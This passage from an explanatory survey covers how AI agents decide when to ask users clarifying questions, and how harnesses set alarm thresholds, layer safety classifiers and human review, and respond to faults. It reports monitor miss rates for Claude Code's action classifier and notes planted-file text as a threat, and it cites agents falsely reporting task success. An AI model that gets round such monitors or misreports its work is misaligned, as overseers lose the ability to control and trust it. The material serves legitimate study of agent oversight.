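The products are 0.175 and 0.075. Rescaled to add up to 1, they give 70% for Thursday's order and 30% for Tuesday's. The next message updates these numbers again.

In practice, a language model has to supply both the list of possible intents and the probability of each message, because real requests come with neither.

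### Three rules for asking

The simplest rule is an uncertainty threshold. The agent asks until its confidence in one intent reaches a set level, such as 80%.

A rule based on expected information gain selects the question that is expected to reduce the entropy of the belief most. At 70% and 30%, the entropy is 0.61 nats, and a clear answer to "Tuesday's or Thursday's?" removes all of it. If the agent also doesn't know whether the order was a gift, and considers both equally likely, asking about that would remove 0.69 nats. The rule therefore selects the gift question, even though the answer doesn't affect which order to cancel.

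Value of information, an idea from the decision theory of the 1960s, counts only what improves the result. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, define it for a question q with possible answers y as

VoI(q) = Σ p(y) V(b_y) − V(b)

Here V(b) is the expected value of the best action under the current belief b, and V(b_y) is the expected value of the best action after the agent updates its belief on answer y. The agent asks the question when this difference exceeds the penalty for asking. The gift question has no value because the best action is the same whatever the customer replies.

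Suppose the right action is worth 1 and asking a question subtracts 0.1. A wrong cancellation might be worth −5 if the shop can't restore the order, but still 0.8 if the customer can restore it with one click.

| If the agent cancels the wrong order | Cancel Thursday's order now | Ask first |
|---|---|---|
| The mistake costs 5 | 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 5 = −0.8 | 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 |
| The customer easily corrects it | 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.94 | 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 |

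The agent should ask in the first case and act in the second, but a single confidence threshold would treat them alike because the agent is 70% sure in both. If a correct action is worth 1, a wrong action is worth w, and asking first reduces the value by c, then asking is better when the agent's confidence is below 1 − c/(1 − w). This cutoff is 98.3% in the first case and 50% in the second.

Dong and colleagues tested these ideas with a guessing game in which the model asked questions to identify an animal or diagnose a disease. A correct diagnosis earned ten times the reward of correctly guessing the animal. The table shows Gemini 2.5 Flash's reward after subtracting the penalty for its questions.

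| Cost per question | Value of information | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 (ask until 90% confident) |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 (ask until 90% confident) |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 (always ask five questions) |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 (ask until 50% confident) |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 (never ask) |

The value-of-information rule needed no tuning, whereas the researchers had to search over nine settings to find the best alternative, which changed with the cost. But the rule lost at the two highest costs. With accurate probabilities, it would on average do at least as well as never asking, so the result of −0.96 suggests that the model overestimated how much its questions would help. The model's probabilities were also less well calibrated for diseases than for animals.

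### How REVOIR decides

The guessing game has a fixed list of possible answers, but most requests don't. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, extend the rule to open-ended requests with a system called REVOIR, published in September 2026. One ambiguous question in their tests was "Who played Santa in Miracle on 34th St?", which could refer to the 1947 film or a remake. REVOIR handles such a question in four steps:

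1. **Propose intents.** A language model lists up to five things the user might mean.
2. **Weight them.** The model scores from 0 to 10 how well each intent fits the conversation, and the system rescales the scores to add up to 1.
3. **Simulate answers.** The model writes five possible questions. For each question, it imagines the reply of a user with each intent, updates the weights, drafts a response and scores how well that response would serve the user.
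4. **Compare asking with acting.** The value of asking is the weighted average of those scores, minus the cost of the messages. The value of acting is the weighted average score of a response drafted now, minus its cost. REVOIR asks its best question only if asking has the higher value.

After the user replies, REVOIR starts again from the first step. If the user can correct a response, REVOIR adds the expected benefit of a correction to the value of acting. It estimates the chance of a correction as 1 minus the largest weight, which is 30% for the two orders.

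### REVOIR's results

The first test used ambiguous factual questions. A simulated user answered the agent's questions, and a judge model scored the final answer from 0 to 1. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B. In the last two columns, the user could also correct the agent. REVOIR and the information-gain rule penalize messages only above a word limit, so a looser limit allows more questions.

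| Method | Questions | Score | Questions and corrections | Score with corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVOIR, tight word limit | 1.9 | 0.537 | 2.2 | 0.564 |
| REVOIR, loose word limit | 5.6 | 0.553 | 3.9 | 0.562 |
| Information gain, loose word limit | 9.1 | 0.536 | 10.2 | 0.556 |
| Uncertainty threshold | 3.9 | 0.522 | 11.9 | 0.541 |
| Ordinary prompting | 3.8 | 0.541 | 5.1 | 0.568 |
| Answer at once | 0 | 0.495 | 0 | 0.495 |

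For this small model, REVOIR's main advantage was that it asked fewer questions, since ordinary prompting scored about as well. With GPT-5.4-mini, REVOIR also gave better answers than ordinary prompting when the user couldn't correct them. The information-gain and threshold rules came close to REVOIR but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

A model can sometimes avoid the choice by answering every reading of a question. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, for example, listed the actors from several versions of a film. Its direct answers outscored every interactive method, partly because the judge did not penalise irrelevant detail. This approach works for information but rarely for actions, since an agent that is unsure which of two orders to cancel can't safely cancel both.

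The second test, ADAPT, simulates cooking for a person with unstated preferences, such as a preference for non-dairy milk. The score is the share of those preferences the agent satisfies. Each range in the table covers two groups of simulated people.

| Method | Preferences satisfied | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| REVOIR, with example profiles | 56.0% to 58.8% | about 2 |
| REVOIR, without examples | 49.5% to 51.5% | about 2 |
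| Always ask | 50.8% to 52.1% | about 22 |
| Fine-tuned policy | 42.9% to 44.1% | about 10 |
| Ordinary prompting | 36.1% to 36.8% | about 2 |
| Never ask | 27.5% to 28.6% | 0 |

REVOIR satisfied 56.0% to 58.8% of preferences, compared with about 44% for a policy trained to ask questions, and asked about a fifth as many questions. The 56.0% figure is fairer because it comes from people whose profiles REVOIR had not seen. The examples used for the 58.8% figure included the profiles of the people in the test.

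The rule for asking doesn't explain the whole gain either. In these results, REVOIR kept a separate probability for each preference. When it was given no examples and weighed complete sets of preferences instead, it satisfied only 33% to 36% of preferences, about the same as ordinary prompting.

More reasoning did not produce the same behaviour. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini on the factual questions with ordinary prompting at five levels of reasoning effort. Above the "low" level, it asked very few questions, and its answers improved little. The researchers think the model spent the extra reasoning on improving its answer instead of considering whether it had understood the question. Engineers can't assume that a higher reasoning setting will make an agent check what the user meant.

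### Training a model to ask informative questions

REVOIR simulates many conversations before each decision, which takes time and computation. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a small model, the clarifier, to decide directly whether to ask. After each of the agent's tool calls, the clarifier reads the conversation and either writes a question for the user or stays silent.

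During training, the researchers know the user's true goal G. They reward a question Q and its answer A by how much they raise the probability that the clarifier assigns to a written description of G:

R = [ln P(G | x, Q, A) − ln P(G | x)] / L

Here x is the conversation so far and L is the number of tokens in the description. If the average log-probability per token rises from −1.2 to −0.9, the reward is 0.3. Asking nothing gives a reward of 0, and a distracting question can give a negative reward, so the clarifier learns when not to ask.

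The test used τ-bench, in which agents serve simulated retail and airline customers. The 1.7-billion-parameter clarifier was trained only on retail tasks. Across five agent models, it raised the average success rate from 23.6% to 27.3% and added only 0.3 steps per task. An untrained 8-billion-parameter clarifier lowered the rate to 23.0%. The gain on airline tasks averaged 5.4 percentage points, but there were only 50 of these tasks, so a single task changes the success rate by two percentage points. Still, all five agents improved in both domains.

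As Deng and colleagues raised the maximum number of questions, success rose from about 15% to over 21%, then levelled off or fell. They suggest that extra exchanges clutter the context and distract the agent.

Missing information also explained only a small share of the weakest agents' failures. Qwen3-8B succeeded on 15.4% of tasks when requests were vague and 18% when it received the full intent at the start, so asking the user questions could not have fixed most of its failures.

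### Asking about facts that matter

A benchmark called Ask2Decide tests directly whether agents ask about facts that affect the decision. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, gave agents 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles, and withheld some facts that only the user knew. A solver computes how much each fact matters:

Δ = min over plans x of max{loss of x without the fact, loss of x with the fact}

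This is the loss that even the safest plan can incur when the agent doesn't know whether the fact holds. It is zero if the same plan is best whether or not the fact holds. In one task, the fact that vehicle 1 must return by 10:00 changes the best plan, while the fact that vehicle 2 must return by 10:40 does not. An agent with a solver could try earlier return times for each vehicle and see which ones change the plan, even though the two facts sound equally important.

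By asking questions, four frontier models uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that changed the plan and 32% to 41% of similar facts that didn't, so their questions were only slightly better than indiscriminate ones at finding the facts that mattered. When facts were missing, 58% to 98% of the models' first plans could not be carried out, compared with 5% to 28% when the models had all the facts from the start.

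### Users who miscommunicate

*Beyond Oracle Communication* (Zhang, Chao and colleagues, 2026) presents Drift-Bench++, a benchmark whose simulated users leave out details, start from false premises or express themselves unclearly. Most other tests assume that users know what they want, answer accurately and never tire of questions. In Drift-Bench++, users have limited patience. Each question uses some of it, and a rejected proposal uses more, so an agent can't rely on asking about everything.

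DeepSeek V4 Pro completed more tasks when it used BED-LLM, a method that chooses clarifying questions by expected information gain, than when it never asked. Its success rate rose from 52.5% to 56.0% on web-shopping tasks, from 49.9% to 70.2% on retail-service tasks and from 46.6% to 59.0% on airline tasks. Zhang and colleagues suggest that clarification helps more when the agent changes records, because mistakes about intent then have greater consequences.

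The agent sometimes succeeded without fully understanding the user. With BED-LLM, 26.6% of the shopping runs succeeded after the agent had drawn out all of the hidden intent, and 26.0% succeeded although it had not. A developer who looks only at the success rate might credit the agent's questions for what was a correct guess.

Researchers, most of them at ByteDance, analysed 16,596 sessions from a production agent. Among sessions where two judge models agreed, 23.7% showed some mismatch between what the user wrote and what they intended. Sessions with a mismatch took more tool calls and received lower ratings.

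### Users who change their minds

Users in Drift-Bench++ can also change what they want without announcing it, sometimes because of the agent's question. For example, a customer who wanted a red kettle may decide on a blue one when the agent asks about colours. After such a change, DeepSeek succeeded on 33.3% of retail tasks when it never asked questions and on 59.2% when it used BED-LLM.

Models also struggle when the user states every change openly. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) turned existing benchmark problems into conversations in which the user reveals details, revises them and switches between related tasks. Each conversation ends with the original problem, so the researchers could mark the final answer automatically. The table shows GPT 5.5's accuracy on 200 school mathematics problems.

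| Conversation | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Complete problem in one message | 99.0% |
| Two new details | 96.0% |
| Two revisions | 97.0% |
| Two switches between tasks | 87.5% |
| Two of each | 80.5% |

Part of the difficulty is tracking the user's current intent. After two task switches, GPT 5.1 stated it correctly only 82% of the time, compared with 96% after two revisions. On database queries with task switches, restating the full intent at every turn raised GPT 5.5's accuracy from 65% to 75%, still below the 80% it achieved when given the same problems in one message. Earlier instructions and answers apparently still interfered.

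Many systems also update beliefs in a way that doesn't allow for changes of mind. Bayes' rule, as applied to the two orders, assumes that the intent stays fixed, so old messages keep counting against a new intent. REVOIR has the same weakness on factual questions, because its scoring prompt penalises an intent if any of the user's replies contradicts it. If a customer asks for red and later for blue, the earlier message lowers the score of the correct intent. A system for long conversations needs to give less weight to statements that the user has since replaced.

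### Goals the user never stated

Users may also leave out a goal because they misunderstand what the agent knows or can do. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, November 2026) studies this with formal planning puzzles. In one, a robot's known goal is to put block 5 on block 1, but the person also wants it to put block 3 on block 4 and hold block 2. The model receives the known goal, the person's mistaken beliefs about the starting state, and the plan the person expects. It must name every goal and add no others.

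No model asked a question on its own, but the prompt asked directly for the goals, which gave little encouragement to ask. The researchers then told the models to write questions, had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B answer them as the person, and repeated the test. With one prompt wording, Gemma-4-26B's share of fully correct answers on the block puzzles rose from 11% to 47%. With a second wording, Qwen3.5-27B's share on puzzles about planetary rovers fell from 52% to 37%. Across all five kinds of puzzle, the second wording raised Gemma's average from 18% to 24% and lowered Qwen's from 29% to 24%.

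One reason is that the models invented goals. After the questions and answers, Qwen added goals that the person didn't have in 36% of its answers, up from 11%. The simulated person also caused confusion by sometimes giving false information, such as saying that an incomplete list of goals was complete. At other times it listed every goal, leaving the model nothing to infer. The study is therefore weak evidence of how much a reliable person's answers would help.

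### Simulated users and missing guesses

Nearly all of these results depend on a language model that plays the user, and it may be more or less helpful than a person. Tang and colleagues compared simulated users with 19 human participants on 22 of their planning tasks. After the agent proposed a wrong plan, 43% of people's replies left out the fact that would correct it, compared with 7% of replies from an ordinary simulated user. An agent tested only on that simulator would appear to recover from mistakes more easily than it would with people. The researchers used the human sessions to build a more realistic simulator.

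Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also checked their simulated user against people, who agreed with 72 of its 89 verdicts on whether an answer was satisfactory. People agreed with only 8 of its 18 rejections. The check did not test whether people would answer the agent's questions as the simulated user did.

Whether an agent should ask depends partly on how likely the customer is to answer clearly. Suppose a correct cancellation is worth 1, a wrong one is worth 0, and asking first subtracts 0.1. If the agent is 70% confident that the customer wants to cancel, acting is worth 0.7, and asking is worth 0.9 if the customer answers clearly. If only a quarter of customers do, and the rest say something like "whatever you think", asking is worth 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.6, or 0.675. Acting is then the better choice, and an agent that assumes customers will always answer clearly will ask too often.

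The calculation also depends on the model's own list of intents. Suppose the customer means a monthly subscription, which the agent has not considered. REVOIR simulates replies only from users whose intents are on the list, so it gives no value to the chance that the customer will say "neither". If the agent asks anyway, the reply may lead it to add the subscription to the list. But if every intent on the list points to the same action, REVOIR gives asking no value, and the agent acts without discovering its mistake.

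An open question, such as "Is there anything else I should know?", could reveal such an intent, but many simulators discourage it. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026), for example, the simulated user may answer only the point asked about and must push back on vague questions. Deng and colleagues used a similarly strict simulated user because otherwise the clarifier could earn rewards by asking generic questions that prompted the user to reveal everything. These rules encourage precise questions, but they also penalise open ones that a real user might answer with the fact the agent had missed.

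## False alarms, cost and what to do after an alarm

A needless question takes a little of the user's time. A false alarm from any other detector can interrupt a run that was going well or lead people to ignore the next alarm. Because most steps have no problem, most of the alarms from even a good detector can be false.

### Why rare faults make a good detector noisy

Suppose 20 of 1,000 steps are faulty. A detector with 80% recall and a 10% false alarm rate flags 16 of the faulty steps and 98 of the 980 sound ones, so only 14% of its 114 alarms are correct. If the false alarm rate were 1%, it would raise about 26 alarms, and 62% of them would be correct.

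False alarms also add up over a run. If they occur independently, a 50-step run with no faults has a 99.5% chance of at least one false alarm at a rate of 10% per step, 39% at 1%, and 5% at 0.1%. In practice, false alarms may cluster in the same runs, which would leave more runs without any. Even so, a harness that stops at every alarm needs a much lower false-alarm rate per step than Yeats and colleagues' probes had when tuned for high recall.

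*AgentForesight* (2026) tested models that audit runs in progress. GPT-4.1 raised an alarm in 85.8% of sound runs, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 68.6% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 43.2%. A 7-billion-parameter model trained for the task did so in 2.4%.

Checking only finished runs avoids the build-up of false alarms, but many alarms can still be false when faults are rare. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) describes a small classifier that looks for customer-service runs in which the agent wrongly reports success. When it flagged 10% of runs, it caught 72% of these cases, and half of its alarms were false. The strongest judge model caught only 13% when flagging the same share of runs.

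Rare faults also make a detector hard to evaluate in use. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) reports a trial in a production agent system, with analysis rules fixed in advance. The detector raised no alarms in 12 days, so its precision could not be calculated.

### Setting a threshold from costs

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, give a formula for deciding when OpenAI's code reviewer should report a possible bug. Reporting is worthwhile if

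pS − V − (1 − p)F > 0

Checking an alarm is worthwhile when p > (V + F)/(S + F), where p is the probability that the alarm is right, S is the loss that a correct alarm prevents, V is the loss from checking the alarm, including the delay, and F is the further loss from a false alarm.

Suppose checking an alarm takes 2 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 3. If a fault takes 20 minutes to repair, an alarm is worth raising when it has at least a 22% chance of being right, and if the repair takes 100 minutes, 5% is enough. The table applies these times to the 1,000 steps above and compares the total minutes lost at two thresholds for the same detector.

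| Cost of a missed fault | No detector | 50% recall, 1% false alarms | 80% recall, 10% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 400 | 269 | 602 |
| 100 minutes | 2,000 | 1,069 | 922 |

The more sensitive setting is worse than having no detector when faults do little harm, but it is the best of the three options when they do serious harm. An engineer can do this calculation with error rates measured on labelled runs, without relying on the detector's own probabilities.

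OpenAI's team favoured precision over recall because developers stop using a reviewer that raises too many false alarms. That makes sense for code that will go through further review and testing. An irreversible action gets no later check and S may be very large, so the harness should stop it at a much lower probability of a fault. *AgentTether* (2026) does this, with its most sensitive thresholds for destructive actions and its least sensitive for gathering information.

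A harness that stops every irreversible action may add few alarms. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) analysed almost a million tool calls by Anthropic customers' agents and found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Claude classified the calls from limited context, so this figure is uncertain.

Sometimes no available check is good enough to justify an action. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) compares acting, checking and abstaining when an agent relies on something it remembers. If a memory has a 10% chance of being wrong and a checker is right 90% of the time, a memory that the checker confirms still has a 0.01/0.82, or 1.2%, chance of being wrong. If abstaining means a loss of 1 unit, acting on a confirmed memory makes sense only when a mistake would mean a loss of less than 82 units. Above that, the agent should abstain whatever the result of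 the check, so there is no reason to run it.

A monitor can meet a conventional target for false alarms and still raise far too many to break even. *RESCUE* (2026) evaluated monitors for robots. One caught 88% of failures with a false alarm rate of 7.3%, but it would have needed a rate of about 1% or less to break even.

### From cheap checks to expensive ones

A harness can run checks that need little compute on every step, and run those that need more only on steps that are doubtful or risky. The table lists the checks from least to most compute, with published times where they exist.

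| Check | Extra model calls | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| Structural check | None | 7 millionths of a second per run (Gurram) |
| Score from a single run | None for token probabilities or a small classifier, one for stated confidence | 1.2 milliseconds for a classifier (*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*) |
| Evidence check | None for a lookup, one or more for interpreting text | 1.5 milliseconds for a lookup (Shan and colleagues) |
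| Judge | One or more | 4 seconds (*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*) to 18 seconds (Shan and colleagues) |
| Panel | Two to seven | 1.5 to 4 seconds (He and Yu) |
| Human | None | As long as the person takes to respond |

The times come from different systems and tasks, so only large differences between them are meaningful. A panel can be faster than a single judge if its members run in parallel and each processes less text. Comparing repeated runs adds at least two full runs of the agent, so it often takes more computation than any other automatic check.

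*When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) derives a rule for when to follow a cheap check with an expensive one. Let w be the cheap check's calibrated probability that an answer is right. If the expensive check costs 1 unit, wrongly accepting an answer costs a, and wrongly rejecting one costs b, then accepting has an expected cost of a(1 − w) and rejecting has an expected cost of bw. The system should choose whichever of the three options has the lowest expected cost. With a = 20 and b = 5, it accepts answers when w is above 95%, rejects them when w is below 20%, and sends the rest to the expensive check. With a = 1,000, it accepts only when w is above 99.9%.

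On small Sudoku puzzles, an algorithm based on this rule solved 43.1% with an average of 2.9 resource-intensive checks per puzzle. Running that check at every step solved 44.2% with an average of 5.3 checks, and using only the lighter check solved 33.6%. The savings were smaller on hard mathematics problems, where the lighter check's scores were less decisive.

The rule fails when the cheap check gives a wrong answer with high confidence, as happens when an agent repeats the same error in every sample. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) calculates the effect for a panel whose members have a 10% chance of a shared failure, during which each is wrong 90% of the time. Using the expensive check only on close votes left 10.0% of verdicts wrong, compared with 9.4% when the same number of cases was chosen at random. Random selection did better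 because 24% of unanimous verdicts were wrong, and checking only close votes misses those errors. Kiyani and colleagues' algorithm therefore also sends a small random share of confident cases to the expensive check.

### Layered checks in deployed coding agents

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a sequence of checks in its coding agent. Fixed rules allow read-only actions, and the harness also allows edits inside the project folder. For other actions, a model first runs as a fast filter that outputs only yes or no. If the filter flags an action, the model checks it again with step-by-step reasoning, and the harness blocks the action only if this second check also flags it.

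The fast filter alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic staff. Adding the reasoning stage cut this to 0.4% but raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17%. These miss rates were measured on only 52 real cases. If 10 of 10,000 actions were dangerous, the filter alone would catch about nine of them and block 849 harmless actions, while both stages would catch about eight and block 40 harmless actions.

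The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tool results. This makes it harder for text planted in a file to mislead the classifier, but it also means the classifier can't distinguish a job number the agent looked up from one it invented. Catching that kind of hallucination requires a separate evidence check.

Human review is the last check, but it can work poorly when people see too many harmless requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study of 1,053 paid testers in which a clearly dangerous command replaced one ordinary permission request. Only 13.6% of testers refused it, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic has an interest in the result, and the testers, who were working in a test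 environment, might have been more careful with their own code. Still, the decline suggests that a harness should save human review for the few actions that most need it.

### Conformal methods for locating an error

Once a run has failed, undoing the damage requires knowing where it went wrong, and judges often name the wrong step. Feng, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Agent Error Attribution*, instead return a block of consecutive steps that contains the decisive error with a chosen probability, such as 80%. One version of the method works as follows:

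1. Collect failed runs in which the decisive error is known, and have a model give every step a suspicion score.
2. For each run, add the scores from the first step through the decisive error, then divide by the number of steps in the run.
3. Sort the results. With 99 runs and a target of 80%, the 80th smallest is the threshold.
4. In a new failed run, keep the longest opening stretch whose total, divided by the run's length, does not exceed the threshold.

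If the new run comes from the same source as the 99 others, its result is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks. It therefore has an 80% chance of being among the lowest 80, in which case the block includes the error. This 80% chance holds even if the suspicion scores are bad, although bad scores can make the blocks longer.

The guarantee requires the runs to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. It holds only on average over all runs, so coverage could be 95% on one type of task and 50% on another. The method also assumes that every failed run has a single decisive error, but Rahman and colleagues found no such error in about 43% of failures.

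A change in the tasks can break the guarantee without warning. Suppose most errors in the calibration runs come early, so the method learns to keep about the first third of each run. If a new tool makes errors equally likely at every step, that part will contain only about a third of the errors instead of 80%. A new model or a different mix of requests could have the same effect, so an engineer has to label recent failures and recalibrate.

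A valid block can also be too long to help much. On 184 real failures, with a target of 80%, the best method removed only 31% of the steps. On mathematics runs with mostly early errors, this version removed 59% to 71%. On those runs, a judge model barely better than guessing did about as well as a trained one, so most of the benefit came from knowing where errors usually occur.

Feng and colleagues also restarted failed mathematics runs from the beginning of the block. This solved 68% to 77% of the tasks, compared with 67% to 76% when they restarted from the single most suspicious step. The differences are within the margin of error.

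Conformal methods can also limit false alarms, but a detector can meet such a limit by never raising an alarm. In tests of *PrefixGuard* (2026) with a limit of 10%, 25 of 48 monitors did this. The method worked better on customer-service tasks, where one configuration caught 84% of failures with a false alarm rate of 8.8%.

### Choosing a response

The best response to an alarm depends on what caused the fault and whether the action has already run.

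| Response | When it fits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Retry the step | The error is random and the action has not run or is safe to repeat | The agent makes a consistent error again |
| Correct with feedback | The detector can say what is wrong | A false alarm derails a sound run |
| Ask the user | The user has information that the agent lacks | Needless interruptions |
| Abstain | A wrong result is worse than none | The harness withholds right results |
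| Undo | The harness has saved an earlier state | Emails, payments and other outside effects remain |
| Escalate to a person | The stakes are high or the alarms continue | The person approves out of habit |

The same detector can trigger two different responses if each has its own threshold. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) monitored coding agents for repetitive behaviour. At a strict threshold, the monitor raised no false alarms but caught only 11.3% of failures, so this setting suits automatic resets. At a looser threshold, it caught 85.2% of failures and 86.4% of its alarms were correct, so this setting suits alerts to a person.

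### When intervening does harm

Predicting a failure correctly does not guarantee that an intervention will prevent it. Lin and colleagues distinguish the risk of failure from the intervention advantage, which is how much acting now would improve the outcome. If a run will fail whatever the harness does, its risk is high but the advantage is zero.

*The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) measured this by running agents on the same tasks with and without a critic, a small model trained to predict failure. The critic had an AUROC of 0.94. When it predicted failure, the harness either undid the last action and let the agent retry, or kept the action and added a warning. The table shows success rates on trivia questions and simulated household tasks.

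| Agent model and task | No critic | Undo and retry | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B, trivia | 57.0% | 53.3% | 51.3% |
| GLM-4.7, trivia | 70.3% | 70.3% | 67.3% |
| MiniMax-M2.1, trivia | 64.0% | 38.0% | 34.7% |
| Qwen-3-8B, household | 5.8% | 7.9% | 8.6% |

On the trivia questions, every harmful case examined came from an intervention in the first two steps, when the agent would otherwise have succeeded immediately. A single undo often made it abandon a correct answer and start searching. Adding a specific explanation of the suspected problem to the warning did not reliably help. Qwen's success rate rose from 49.7% to 54.0%, still below its rate without a critic, and MiniMax's fell from 36.7% to 24.7%.

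Vasudev and colleagues explain the results with three rates. Let p be the share of runs that fail without intervention, r the share of those that the intervention rescues, and d the share of successful runs that it ruins. The change in the success rate is

pr − (1 − p)d

so intervening helps only if p > d/(r + d). In a pilot with Qwen on household tasks, r was about 12% and d about 56%, which puts the cutoff at 82%. The agent failed 89% of the time, so the formula predicted a gain of about 4.5 points. If the agent had failed only 30% of the time, the same r and d would have cost it 36 points.

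They recommend estimating these rates on 50 to 100 tasks before deployment. This is sensible, but such a small pilot gives only rough estimates. At a success rate of 11%, 50 tasks yield only five or six successful runs from which to estimate d.

A better critic would not have changed much. Undoing actions only in runs that were going to fail would have raised the harness's success on the trivia questions by just 4 to 8 points. Perfectly choosing the better of two finished runs would have raised it by 7 to 11 points. The critic's AUROC is also calculated across different tasks, so it may partly reflect task difficulty, as Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues showed for other predictors. Versions of the critic with 14 billion parameters predicted failures no better than the one used, which had 0.6 billion. Larger agents did not consistently handle interruptions better, and MiniMax, a large model,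 lost the most.

### Waiting for the agent to recover

Agents fix many mistakes themselves. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 1,403 errors by agents using computers and websites. The agents resolved 725 of them (52%) without outside help. The median recovery took two steps on computer tasks and three on web tasks, although some took dozens. An immediate correction would often have interrupted a recovery already under way.

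Duan and colleagues trained a predictor to identify which errors would persist. It found 59% to 75% of the persistent errors, depending on the agent's model, but they did not test whether intervening in those cases helped. Waiting is also unsuitable for irreversible actions, because an agent that notices a deletion two steps later can't undo it.

### Blocking actions before they run

The harness can refuse such actions and let the agent look for another way. In Claude Code, the harness sends the agent the reason for each refusal and prompts the user after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. A false alarm then usually leads to one retry instead of ending the run.

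*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system that OpenAI uses in Codex. In its illustration of internal use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stay within a restricted environment and need no review. A separate agent reviews the other 720 and refuses seven. After four of the refusals, the original agent finds a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stops and asks the user. Review therefore rarely stops the work, but the figures don't include how many of the seven refused actions were dangerous.

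Anthropic has some evidence that blocking reduces harm in real use. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, it found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions with the classifier. However, users chose which mode to use, a model graded the harm, and the comparison covers only flagged sessions, so it can't show how much of the difference the classifier caused. It also can't show whether refusals made agents fail at tasks they would otherwise have completed.
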